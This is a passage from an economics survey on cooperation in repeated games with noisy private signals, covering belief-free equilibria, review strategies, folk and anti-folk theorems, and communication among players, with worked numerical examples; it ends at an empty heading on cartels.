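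Heller accepts that neutral stability may be too strict a test. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium fails it, although play can average out to that equilibrium over time. Heller therefore proposes a milder test, *weak stability*, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of successful invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only symmetric belief-free equilibrium that passes. Most of the cooperative ones in the literature fail because permanent defectors can invade them directly. Similarly, in symmetric coordination games and many public-goods games, only unconditional play of a stage-game equilibrium passes. For chicken, the result depends on whether the repeated game has any evolutionarily stable strategy, which is an open question under private monitoring.

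Bhaskar and Obara's mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection has the same weakness. Permanent defection is a best reply to the mixture because it is one of the two strategies being mixed, so defectors can take over.

Cooperation can be stable if players have strict incentives. Kandori's rule of cooperating after a good signal and defecting after a bad one meets even the strictest test of stability, but it needs correlated signals. Heller adds that equilibria in which players report their signals to each other are neutrally stable. It is unknown whether cooperation can be stable with independent signals and no communication. This matters for competition law because, if it cannot, firms with such signals would have to talk to each other to collude.

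### Small shocks to payoffs

Another objection is that an indifferent player has no reason to randomise in exactly the proportions that the equilibrium needs. Harsanyi gave the standard answer in 1973. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, such as mood or convenience. Players do what is best for them that day, and their choices look random to others who cannot see the reasons. A mixed equilibrium is *purifiable* if it is the limit of equilibria of games with these private variations as the variations shrink to zero.

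Generous tit-for-tat does not fit this account easily. Suppose the cost of cooperating varies slightly from round to round. A player cooperates whenever the cost is below some cut-off, which depends on how much cooperating today will improve the partner's behaviour tomorrow. Yesterday's signal does not affect that improvement, because the partner will respond only to a signal they have not yet received. The cut-off is therefore the same after good and bad signals, so the player cooperates equally often after both, and the partner no longer has a reason to cooperate. Wolitzky raises the same doubt: if players are otherwise indifferent, small changes in taste should decide what they do, not irrelevant information about the past.

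*Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) examined the problem under perfect monitoring. It gave each player an independent private payoff shock in every round and studied the one-round-memory strategies that Ely and Välimäki had used. For almost all shock distributions, these strategies are not the limit of any equilibria with one-round memory as the shocks shrink to zero. But if players can remember the whole game, every completely mixed equilibrium (one that gives both actions positive probability after every history) is purifiable.

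Longer memory helps because tiny shocks make behaviour very sensitive to incentives. If the cost of cooperating is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.01 of its usual level, changing the benefit of cooperating by 0.007 changes the probability of cooperation by 0.37. The partner can create this small difference in benefit by making later reactions depend slightly on earlier events. Those reactions need small incentives of their own, which must come from still later behaviour, and so on without end. The strategy must then depend on more than the latest signal, which removes much of its appeal.

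The result answers the objection in principle, but only for perfect monitoring. Wolitzky calls the purifiability of belief-free equilibria a subtle issue that is "not fully understood". The mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection does better on this test because, as Heller notes, it can be purified in a simple way.

### Errors about the error rate

Generous tit-for-tat also requires players to know how accurate the signals are. Compte and Postlewaite (2013) argue in *Belief free equilibria* that belief-free constructions are fragile when shocks affect monitoring. In the running example, a retaliation intensity of 0.37 makes the loss and gain from cooperating equal if 10 per cent of signals are wrong. If the true figure is 15 per cent, a player who cooperates loses 0.357 and gains only about 0.31, so the best reply is to defect in every round. At 5 per cent the gain is 0.40, and the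 best reply is to cooperate in every round. The relevant error rate is that of the partner's signals, which the player never sees.

Heller, however, cites Sugaya and Takahashi's finding that, generically, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in the monitoring structure. Combining this with the instability result, Heller suggests that defection may be the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands small changes in both monitoring and opponents' behaviour.

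### Plausible cooperation

Compte and Postlewaite (2010), in *Plausible Cooperation*, respond by limiting what players can do. Each player is in one of two moods, Normal or Upset, and chooses only how to act in each. A bad signal makes a Normal player Upset. In the basic model, a public event occurs with some probability each round and returns both players to Normal. The moods are involuntary. To illustrate this, the paper cites an experiment in which a stranger insulted American students. Stress hormones rose in Southerners, who then behaved more aggressively, while Northerners reacted much less.

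The natural plan is to cooperate when Normal and defect when Upset. Take the payoffs and the 10 per cent error rate of the running example, very patient players, and a 60 per cent chance of a reset each round. Against a partner who follows this plan, a player's four options have these long-run averages:

| Player's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperate when Normal, defect when Upset | 0.921 |
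| Always cooperate | 0.915 |
| Always defect | 0.848 |
| Defect when Normal, cooperate when Upset | 0.790 |

The plan is strictly the best of the four, so it does not rely on players being exactly indifferent. It remains an equilibrium for any temptation between about 0.27 and 0.47 (with *g* = *l*), and also if the error rate is 5 or 15 per cent instead of 10. The lower limit exists because a player who ignores bad signals avoids some breakdowns but loses *l* whenever the partner is Upset. If *l* is too small, ignoring bad signals is better.

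Not every simple rule sustains cooperation. Tit-for-tat, for example, is the same plan except that a good signal, instead of a public event, ends the Upset mood. With very patient players in the running example, two tit-for-tat players would fall into long spells of retaliation and average only 0.5, while a player who always cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner would get 0.86. Compte and Postlewaite prove that if a good signal ends the Upset mood, both players defect in either mood, except at the single error rate where tit-for-tat leaves the partner indifferent, which is 36.8 per cent in this example.

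Cooperation can recover without the public event if players get upset only some of the time and occasionally forget a grievance, or if one player leads by resuming cooperation first while the other waits for a good signal.

Cooperation in this model depends largely on the restriction on strategies, however. Just after a reset, both players know that they are Normal, so a bad signal in that round must be false. A player who could reason freely would ignore it, as player 1 did under grim trigger, but Compte and Postlewaite's players get upset anyway. An equilibrium in which both always defect also remains, and the model does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

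Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, limit players' understanding instead of their strategies. Their players consult records of earlier games, which show actions but not signals, and compare how often people cooperated before and after the first defection. In an example with two recorded games, the rate falls from 5/8 to 1/4. Players conclude that defecting would make their partner much less cooperative, so they usually have a strict incentive to cooperate. The records also include short relationships in which everyone defected. Because players cannot identify these, they are never certain that a partner will cooperate, and they treat bad signals as evidence of defection.

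This reasoning overstates how strongly partners respond. Cooperation can begin even when signals are pure noise and a defection cannot influence the partner, because players mistake a pattern in the records for a cause. When players also take into account which of the two has defected, Jehiel and Samuelson's proof of cooperation requires accurate signals.

### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012 Press and Dyson discovered *zero-determinant strategies*, a related way to control a partner's payoff. A player using one forces a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. An *equalizer* is the special case that fixes the partner's payoff, as generous tit-for-tat does. An *extortionate* strategy ensures the player gets at least as much as the partner, while a *generous* one lets the partner get more.

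In the running example, these relationships follow from simple arithmetic. Let *x* and *y* be the discounted shares of rounds in which the player and the partner cooperate. Because *g* = *l*, their payoffs are

(1 + *g*)*y* − *gx* for the player and (1 + *g*)*x* − *gy* for the partner.

If the player responds only to the latest signal, an increase in *y* raises *x* by δ(1 − 2ε)(r_c − r_d) times that increase. Both payoffs are therefore linear in *y*. At the retaliation intensity of generous tit-for-tat, the partner's payoff does not depend on *y*. With stronger retaliation, both payoffs rise as the partner cooperates more.

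*Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) searched all strategies that depend only on the last round. It found that, even with private errors, only zero-determinant strategies and unconditional ones, which ignore what happened, can enforce a linear relationship. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) added discounting and found that equalizers can exist only if the error rate is below 1/(2 + *g* + *l*), or 36.8 per cent in the running example, whether or not the players' errors are correlated. At a 10 per cent error rate, an equalizer can impose payoffs from 0.045 to 0.955, the same range as for two-state belief-free strategies, so noise constrains both approaches equally. An equalizer also does not protect its user from a partner who always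 defects.

Zero-determinant strategies with stronger retaliation do penalise such a partner. Suppose both players in the running example cooperate after half of all bad signals instead of 63 per cent. Against a partner who does this, a player averages 0.94 by always cooperating, 0.93 by retaliating in the same way, and 0.81 by always defecting. This is not an equilibrium, since each player could gain about 0.009 by never retaliating, but players who do not notice or care about so small a gain could keep cooperating. In Heller's kind of population, a few permanent defectors would now die out. But unconditional cooperators could slowly spread, and once they made up about 27 per cent of the population, defecting would again give the highest payoff.

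## Judging a partner over many rounds, and the limits of doing so

Under generous tit-for-tat, players respond to one signal at a time, so patience beyond the threshold does not reduce the payoff they lose to noise. With a *review strategy*, they judge a partner on a whole block of signals and can make far fewer mistakes.

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, worked out such a strategy for an employer who sees only whether an agent succeeds or fails in each round, not how hard the agent works. The agent's effort determines the probability of success. Paying by results would encourage effort but expose a cautious agent to bad luck, so the contract they would agree on for a single round is inefficient. Radner's employer instead pays a fixed wage for *R* rounds and then counts the successes. If the agreed effort succeeds with probability *a* in each round, the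 agent's quota is *Ra* − *B*, where *B* is an allowance for bad luck. An agent who meets the quota begins a new review at the same wage. One who misses it must first spend *M* rounds under the single-round contract.

The allowance has to grow faster than √*R*, the rate at which chance variation in the number of successes grows, so that an agent who keeps to the agreement hardly ever fails a long review. It also has to grow more slowly than *R*, so that the shortfall the employer tolerates per round shrinks towards zero. Radner showed that sufficiently patient parties can therefore come as close as they like to an efficient outcome. The employer might also cheat, for example by withholding the wage once an agent who is sure to pass has stopped trying. The agent deters this by threatening to work only as hard as the single-round contract would justify.

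An agent who has already met the quota, or can no longer reach it, has no reason to make an effort for the rest of the review. Radner suggested sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the agent and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls, but did not know whether these changes would produce the best possible outcome at a given δ. In this setting coasting does limited harm, because an agent who coasts after meeting the quota has already delivered nearly all the successes the employer expected.

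### A review in numbers

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can review each other over blocks of rounds instead of judging each signal separately. In the running example, suppose that 30 per cent of signals are wrong, an error rate at which generous tit-for-tat yields a payoff of only 0.73, and that each block lasts 20 rounds. A partner who always cooperates produces six bad signals on average, and one who always defects produces 14. If a partner fails the review with 11 or more bad signals, one who always cooperates fails 1.7 per cent of reviews, compared with 30 per cent when a single signal decides. With blocks of 100 rounds and a threshold of 51, a partner who always cooperates fails only about one review in 100,000.

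However, such lenient thresholds allow small-scale cheating. Suppose the penalty for failing a 20-round review is just large enough that defecting in every round brings no gain. A single defection raises the chance of a bad signal by 40 percentage points, but that signal changes the verdict only if the other 19 rounds produced exactly ten bad signals. This happens 2.2 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty from a single defection is less than a fifth of the gain.

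A threshold of eight bad signals solves this problem. The other rounds produce exactly seven bad signals 15 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty for one defection rises to about 1.6 times the gain. But honest partners now fail 23 per cent of their reviews.

The table gives thresholds that deter both occasional and constant defection. Each player begins by cooperating for a whole block. If the partner fails the review, the player may switch to defecting for whole blocks, with a probability that makes constant cooperation and constant defection equally good for the partner. A player who is defecting keeps reviewing the partner and may switch back to cooperating when the partner passes.

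| Rounds in a block | Bad signals needed to fail | Constant cooperator fails | Constant defector fails | Average payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 3 | 35% | 97% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 8 | 23% | 99.9% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 37 | 8% | almost 100% | 0.97 | 0.992 |

Seven-round reviews work at δ = 0.9. They fail slightly more honest partners than single signals do, but they catch nearly all constant defectors, so the players need a smaller penalty per round. Longer reviews bring players much closer to full cooperation, but only if the players expect to meet many more times. At δ = 0.992, a relationship lasts 125 rounds on average.

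### When players can guess the verdict

These figures assume that players cannot tell how their own reviews are going. If the signals were public, a player with at most two bad signals after 15 rounds could not reach eight by the end of the block, and so could defect in the last five rounds without risk. About one honest player in eight would be in this position. A player who already had eight bad signals would also lose nothing by defecting.

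Private signals cause the same problem if their errors are correlated. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives the example of a year-long review in which each day's signal is good with probability 0.6 if the partner cooperates and 0.3 if the partner defects. A cooperative partner should produce about 219 good signals. If the reviewer has already counted 250, punishment would make no sense, but a partner who can infer this from their own signals will stop cooperating.

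Conditionally independent signals remove the temptation. A player's own signals then give information about what the partner is doing but not about what the partner has seen. After 19 rounds, the player knows no more about the likely verdict than at the beginning, so it never becomes safe to slack off.

Matsushima's 2004 folk theorem for noisy signals in the two-player prisoner's dilemma relies on this fact. The proof combines reviews with belief-free play, but players need to be indifferent only at the start of each block, between cooperating throughout and defecting throughout, whatever the partner has seen. They strictly prefer either of these to mixing the two within a block. Because longer blocks make false verdicts rarer, the loss from noise disappears as δ approaches 1. According to an abstract of an earlier version, Matsushima (2001), *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring*, the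 players do not have to randomise or know how accurate each other's signals are.

The independence assumption is restrictive because, for example, two firms' sales rise and fall together with the economy. Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, showed that reviews can still work if each firm counts an event that is more likely when its rival undercuts it but equally likely in a boom and a recession. When there are enough different signals, such an event, or a random combination of events with the same property, nearly always exists. The rival then cannot infer from its own sales how often the firm has counted this event. Matsushima concluded, against Stigler, that two patient firms could sustain a full cartel even if they could cut prices secretly and never spoke to each other.

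*Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* (Yamamoto, 2012) extends the method to larger groups. With more than two players, those who want to punish a defector have to act together, even though they may have reached different conclusions from their private reviews. The players therefore use some blocks to communicate through their actions and others to agree on what was communicated. This gives a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, and the results still hold if signals are almost independent. In many other games, these strategies achieve only some of the payoffs in the folk theorem.

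All these equilibria also share the weakness of belief-free strategies, since a partner who defects in every block does as well as one who cooperates.

### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

In the game between a buyer and a seller, belief-free strategies wasted part of the gains from trade. In *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring*, Hörner and Olszewski (2006) overcame this limitation for games with any finite number of players and actions. They assumed that signals are private but almost always correct, and that the possible payoffs vary enough that each player can be rewarded or punished separately. The players don't need to communicate or observe a public random event.

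The construction divides the game into phases of several rounds. At the start of each phase, every player privately chooses between a good plan and a bad one. In a two-player game, each player's choice determines whether the other's average payoff is high or low. Both plans are optimal whatever the partner's plan, so beliefs about the partner's plan do not matter at that point. During the phase, however, a player's best action can depend on what the partner has seen since the phase began. The player has to guess what that was, and can do so reliably because errors are rare. At the end of the phase, each player uses what they saw to decide which plan to follow next.

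The guessing limits the theorem to nearly perfect signals. Sugaya's 2012 paper explains why replacing each round of a phase with a long review is not enough to handle noisier ones. During a review, a player gradually learns what the partner is doing, which changes the player's beliefs about what the partner saw in earlier reviews, and therefore about what to do now. Over hundreds of rounds, these beliefs become very hard to track.

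Sugaya first solved the problem for players who can send messages. Before each review, a player announces the action they will take in it. If the announcement is wrong given what the partner has seen, the partner changes strategy to make the announced action the best one, and lowers the player's later payoff as a penalty for the error. The player so has to work out the right action only once per review, and can then stop updating. In related papers, Sugaya replaced the messages with actions that encode them.

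This programme led to Sugaya (2022), *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, which proves the folk theorem for two-player games in all but exceptional cases, provided that each player can receive a large enough variety of signals. The signals need not be accurate or independent, and the players do not need to exchange messages or observe a public random event. Under these conditions, two patient players can in principle cooperate on private evidence alone.

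### What the folk theorems leave open

These theorems establish that some δ below 1 is sufficient, but the strategies behind them may require a δ extremely close to 1, so they do not show that a real relationship is long enough. In Sugaya's construction, reviews are parts of a longer phase, and players must discount the future very little over the whole phase. If a phase contained ten year-long reviews like the one in the example, it would last a decade. The players would also have to carry out an elaborate code without mistakes. A folk theorem also does not predict which equilibrium they will reach.

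The strategies may also need to match δ precisely. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines which strategies remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. Grim trigger under perfect monitoring does, and in the running example it is an equilibrium at any δ of 0.26 or more. Generous tit-for-tat does not, because a retaliation intensity of 0.37 makes a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting only at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.95, a player who cooperates gives up 0.357 now for a future gain of 0.377, and so should cooperate in every round, even after bad signals.

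Cavounidis and colleagues proved that, in the prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent private signals, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that passes this test. Any cooperative equilibrium must leave players indifferent at some point, and a change in δ removes that indifference. The test is demanding, since two people may know roughly how long they will deal with each other, but it matters wherever the length of the relationship is very uncertain.

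### How strong incentives can be

The folk theorems hold the signals fixed and let δ approach 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky asked instead how patience and monitoring together limit what players can achieve. In any Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, whether monitoring is public or private,

deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

The *deviation gain* is what a player would gain on average in the current round by departing from the prescribed actions in some fixed way, such as always defecting. *Payoff variance* measures how much a player's payoff varies across rounds, with later rounds counting for less. It matters because players reward and punish each other by changing one another's payoffs, which they could not do if every round gave the same payoff.

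*Detectability* measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of signal *y* when the player follows the equilibrium, and *p*′(*y*) its probability after the deviation. Detectability is then the χ²-divergence between the two distributions,

χ² = Σ *p*(*y*) × [(*p*(*y*) − *p*′(*y*))/*p*(*y*)]²,

where the sum runs over all the signals. A signal contributes most if it is rare under honest play and becomes much more common after a deviation.

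When a cooperator in the running example defects, the probability of a good signal falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of a bad signal rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The good signal contributes 0.64/0.9 and the bad one 0.64/0.1, for a total of about 7.1. In general, with two signals and an error rate of ε,

χ² = (1 − 2ε)² / [ε(1 − ε)].

At an error rate of 30 per cent this is only 0.76, less than a ninth as much, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

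The proof begins with an imaginary version of the game in which a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately tells each player what to do, while the players see none of the signals. Every equilibrium outcome of the original game is also possible in this version, so any limit on what the mediator can achieve also applies to the original game, however the signals are distributed among the players.

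To deter a deviation, the mediator must make a player's future payoff depend on the signals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a deviation can reduce the expected future payoff by at most the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of that payoff. When signals are weak, the future payoff must therefore vary widely. Because of discounting, this variation must soon appear as differences in the payoffs of actual rounds. Adding up this requirement over the whole game gives the bound.

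The bound is loose for the running example. At δ = 0.9 and an error rate of 30 per cent, it allows an average payoff of up to about 0.99, whereas seven-round reviews achieve 0.80. It is much more restrictive when signals are nearly worthless. If 49 per cent of them are wrong and δ is still 0.9, each player can cooperate in at most about 8 per cent of rounds, whatever strategies they use.

The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of χ² to 1 − δ. If it is very small, players do little more than pursue their immediate interests. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse for public signals that provide separate evidence about each player. If the ratio is large and no signal is too rare, patient players can achieve almost any payoffs that improve on the equilibria of the stage game.

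The gap between these extremes is wide. For a prisoner's dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1 and very short rounds, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculated that an average payoff of 0.9 requires a ratio of at least 2, while their construction guarantees that payoff only when the ratio is about 340 or higher.

### Why longer reviews cannot beat the bound

The square-root limit also applies to reviews. At δ = 0.5, the future is worth as much as the present round, and at δ = 0.99 it is worth 99 times as much. The threat of losing the future could therefore deter a temptation 99 times as large at δ = 0.99, but only if today's signal decided the whole future. The signals in all the other rounds would then have no effect, and players would defect in those rounds.

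Wolitzky explains how a review spreads the threat over many rounds. The longest useful review lasts roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds, because a player would discount a later verdict too heavily. The standard deviation of the number of bad signals is proportional to the square root of the review's length, so the probability that one extra bad signal is decisive is at most about √(1 − δ). At an error rate of 30 per cent, the other 99 rounds of a 100-round review produce any particular number of bad signals at most 9 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the other 19 rounds of a 20-round review. Making a review five times as long therefore multiplies the stakes by five but more than halves the chance that a given signal decides the outcome.

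The square root also limits how quickly players approach full efficiency as they become more patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that, for fixed noisy signals, the gap between equilibrium payoffs and the boundary of feasible payoffs cannot shrink appreciably faster than √(1 − δ). Once players are very patient, a relationship four times as long can therefore be expected to halve this gap at best.

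One advantage of reviews over strategies that depend only on public signals is that players cannot exploit a running count they do not know. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that when signals can distinguish one player's deviations from another's, this secrecy can raise payoffs, but the remaining inefficiency shrinks with the same power of 1 − δ with or without it.

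### Acting more often

Meeting more often raises δ, which helps if every meeting produces a new signal of the same accuracy. But if the players watch a continuous flow of evidence, such as a firm's sales, shorter rounds divide the same evidence into smaller pieces.

Suppose a signal based on a full day's sales is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If firms reconsider their prices every hour instead, 1 − δ falls to about a twenty-fourth of its daily value. If sales arrive steadily, detectability (χ²) falls by about the same factor, so an hourly signal is wrong almost 46 per cent of the time. The ratio of χ² to 1 − δ therefore hardly changes.

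As rounds become very short, the ratio approaches a fixed number that depends on the quality of the evidence and the interest rate. Wolitzky notes that this usually allows partial cooperation. Fuller cooperation requires better evidence per day or a lower interest rate. Looking at the same sales figures more often provides neither, and can even make cooperation impossible, as in the earlier example of partners waiting for a breakthrough.

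### Large groups

Detectability can also be low because one person's conduct hardly affects what others see. A member of a large cartel who sells a little more than agreed barely moves the market price. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, made this idea precise with a concept from computer science. *Differential privacy* was designed to let researchers publish statistics from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Signals are differentially private if, whenever one player changes action, the probability *P* of any event becomes at most

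e^κ × *P* + γ,

where κ and γ are small numbers. The same limit applies when the player changes back. What protects people in a database prevents players from holding one another to account.

Suppose that everyone in a group of 1,000 sees the same estimate of how many members cooperated, which misses the true number by 50 on average. With a standard form of privacy noise, κ is 1/50 and γ is zero, so one member's defection changes the probability of any estimate by only about 2 per cent of its value. Let the best and worst payoffs in a round be 1 and 0. The defection can then lower the member's average future payoff by at most about 0.02, and the strongest possible deterrent, measured in payoffs of the current round, is

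δ/(1 − δ) × 0.02.

At δ = 0.9 this limit is 0.18, so no threat can deter a member who would gain more than 0.18 by defecting. In a group of 10,000 whose estimates are off by 500 on average, the limit is 0.018.

Pai and colleagues proved that, for a fixed δ, play in every round approaches an equilibrium of the stage game as κ and γ approach zero. This is an approximate Nash equilibrium under public monitoring and an approximate correlated equilibrium under private monitoring, because the players' private signals can still coordinate their actions. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, either kind of equilibrium means that almost everyone defects almost all the time. Earlier results of this kind applied only in the limit or to particular strategies, whereas this one bounds cooperation in a group of any given size.

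The folk theorem and this "anti-folk theorem" are compatible because they hold different things fixed. For a given group and given signals, enough patience can restore cooperation, but larger groups need more patience if their members are harder to observe. Size alone does not prevent cooperation. Contagion strategies can sustain it in fairly large groups because each defector's partner sees the defection exactly. The anti-folk theorem also would not apply to a group that published an accurate record of each member's actions.

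## Sharing private observations

Players who cannot watch one another can still build a shared record by telling each other what they saw. In the usual model, all players act, receive their private signals and then simultaneously announce messages. Everyone hears every message, so players can base future actions on the messages as they would on public signals, and the recursive method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti applies again. If the players in the running example always reported honestly, they could use tolerant grim trigger, which yields a payoff of 0.91 when signals are public.

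Players may not want to report their signals honestly. Suppose player 1 sees a bad signal under tolerant grim trigger. Player 1 knows that the partner cooperated, and a truthful report brings a 6 per cent chance that both will defect forever. Player 1 therefore does better to report a good signal, and a partner who expects this can defect safely. Fines create the opposite incentive. If the partner had to pay player 1 0.45 after every bad report, player 1 would report a bad signal in every round. Sugaya points out that no precise evidence exists to expose such a lie.

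### Removing the motive to lie

In 1998 Compte and, separately, Matsushima and Kandori solved this problem by making each player's future payoff independent of that player's own report. Players then neither gain nor lose by lying, so they are willing to report truthfully.

With three players, this need not lower payoffs. Suppose each player can gain 0.357 by defecting, as in the running example, and receives a separate private signal about each of the other two. If player 1 reports a bad signal about player 2, then player 2 pays player 3 a fine of 0.22. The same rule applies to every other report, so a report only moves money between the other two players. Each player has two observers, so a defector expects to pay enough extra in fines to cancel the gain. As with the fines for public signals, the payments balance out on average, so honest players keep the full payoff of 1. Patient players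 can again use future play instead of money.

Matsushima and Kandori's theorem relies on a general version of this arrangement. Its central condition, as McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023) explain in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, is that for any two players, the signals of all the others must be enough to detect a deviation by either one and to show which of the two deviated.

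With only two players, no third player can receive the fine. An accuser who received it would have a reason to make false accusations, so the accused must lose something that the accuser does not gain. In the running example, each player then loses 0.45 in one round out of ten, so the average payoff is 0.955, the same as under generous tit-for-tat.

Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, construct an equilibrium of this kind for a game with *g* = 1, *l* = 2, δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1. Both players report after every round, and a public lottery decides which report counts. If that report is good, they continue to cooperate. If it is bad, both defect for one round (or two, 5 per cent of the time), and then the accused cooperates for a round while the accuser defects. The accuser loses as much in the first part of this punishment as they gain in the second, so they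 have no reason to invent or hide a bad signal. If the accuser reports another bad signal at the end, the punishment starts again.

The players average 0.865 in this equilibrium, and a player who defected once would average 0.848. Unlike under generous tit-for-tat, the players therefore have a strict incentive to cooperate, but they are still indifferent about what to report.

### Reporting less often

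Compte showed that players can deter defection with a smaller expected loss by delaying their reports. Suppose the two players in the running example report only after every second round, and punish a partner only if both signals were bad. An honest partner is then punished one time in 100 instead of one time in ten. A single defection raises the chance of punishment by 8 percentage points instead of 80, so the penalty must be ten times as large. But an honest partner incurs the penalty a tenth as often, so the expected loss per report is still 0.045, and each report now covers two rounds instead of one.

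The table shows how the payoff improves, ignoring discounting within a block. In each round of punishment, the accused loses 1.26 on average and the accuser loses nothing. The players can arrange this with a public lottery. With probability 14/19, the accused cooperates and the accuser defects. Otherwise, both defect.

| Rounds between reports | Chance that an honest partner fails | Rounds of punishment needed | Average payoff |
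|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.35 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5 | 0.978 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 35 | 0.985 |

As in the longer reviews described earlier, players must not be able to guess the verdict in advance. They must therefore keep their signals private until the end of the block, and their errors must be independent.

Longer delays soon require more patience than the players have. With discounting at δ = 0.9, two-round blocks need at least five or six rounds of punishment. Three-round blocks are impossible because even permanent punishment would be too weak.

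### Deciding who is at fault

If player 1 reports a bad signal and player 2 claims to have cooperated, player 2 may have defected, player 1 may have lied, or the signal may have been wrong. Sugaya notes that when two players send a combination of messages that should be rare, they cannot tell which of them is more suspicious. They can still discourage lying by punishing both, for example with a long period of mutual defection, but honest players then suffer whenever the rare combination occurs by chance.

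A third player can sometimes identify who deviated. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies networks in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. Players see their own payoffs but not their neighbours' actions, and they can send messages to anyone. Suppose a player's payoff shows that one of two neighbours has deviated, but not which. Anyone who is a neighbour of the first suspect but not of the second can help. If this witness's payoff has also changed, the first suspect deviated; otherwise, the second did. The witness might refuse to report, so the equilibrium also requires players who have deviated to confess.

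Laclau proved that a folk theorem holds on such a network if and only if, for every pair of players, some third player is a neighbour of one but not the other, and so can tell them apart. A circle of five or more people meets this condition. A team in which everyone's pay depends on everyone's effort does not, because every other member is a neighbour of both players in any pair. In some games, an observer who cannot tell which of two players deviated also cannot punish both, since any action that hurts one rewards the other.

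### Comparing reports

Two players can sustain cooperation without a witness if their signals agree more closely when both cooperate. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, give an example that fits two experts who each answer the same yes-or-no question in every round. An expert cooperates by investigating, which gives the right answer, say, 99 per cent of the time, and defects by guessing. The experts never find out which answer was right, and their expected payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1/2.

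Each expert is equally likely to arrive at yes or no, whatever either of them does, so one answer alone contains no information about anyone's effort. Without communication, both experts therefore always defect, however patient they are. But their answers agree 98 per cent of the time if both investigate and only half the time if either guesses. They can announce their answers after every round, cooperate as long as the answers agree, and defect forever after a disagreement.

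An expert who has investigated does best to tell the truth, because announcing the opposite answer would almost certainly cause a disagreement. An expert who has guessed faces a 50 per cent chance of disagreement whatever they announce. At δ = 0.9 the experts average 0.85, or 0.98 if they use a public lottery to make permanent punishment no more likely than necessary. Both experts suffer after a disagreement, so nobody has to work out who was at fault.

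In 2016 Awaya and Krishna had applied the same idea to Stigler's problem of secret price cuts. In their model, the sales of two firms move together when the firms charge similar prices. If one firm secretly cuts its price, it can no longer predict its rival's sales well from its own, so it does not know what sales figure to report to avoid suspicion.

The correlation must have the right pattern for communication to help. If the experts' answers agreed closely only when both defected, an expert who was supposed to cooperate could defect and announce a random answer, and the reports would look statistically the same as if that expert had cooperated. Communication could not help in that case, and both experts would always defect.

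Awaya and Krishna also measured how little players can achieve without talking. Their bound uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play that each player would accept in advance instead of committing to one fixed action while the others kept to the pattern. Without communication, every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game comes from a pattern in which no player could gain more by refusing than

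*M* × 2*q* × δ²/(1 − δ),

where *M* is the largest payoff in a round, ignoring its sign, and *q* is the most that one player's action can change the probability of anything the others observe. For the experts, *q* is zero. Even if it were 0.001, each expert could investigate in at most about 5 per cent of rounds at δ = 0.9. The bound has no force in the running example, where *q* is 0.8.

For any high but fixed δ, there are therefore some signals under which talking lets players cooperate better. This does not contradict Sugaya's folk theorem without communication, which may require a higher δ and excludes signals like the experts', whose individual probabilities never change.

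### Strict incentives to tell the truth

The 1998 solutions rely on indifference, and an indifferent player might not bother to report accurately. McLean and colleagues therefore required every deviation to lower a player's payoff by at least some fixed amount after every public history. This requirement covers actions and any message that would change future payoffs.

They proved a folk theorem for such *uniformly strict* equilibria. The theorem requires that any deviation that leaves the pattern of messages unchanged already lower the deviator's payoff enough in the current round. Something similar must hold when two players' deviations would change the messages in indistinguishable ways. Unlike Matsushima and Kandori, McLean and colleagues allow the group to use the suspected players' own messages as evidence.

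The theorem also requires each player to have a strict short-run incentive to follow instructions, both in that player's best outcome and under the harshest punishment. The prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement because a player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, and the harshest punishment is mutual defection.

But players cannot strictly prefer to report honestly when their errors are independent. Player 1's signal then contains no information about player 2's, as in Wolitzky's two-round game, so player 1 cannot strictly prefer one report after a good signal and the other after a bad one. Players can check each other's reports only if their errors are correlated.

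### What cartels told each other

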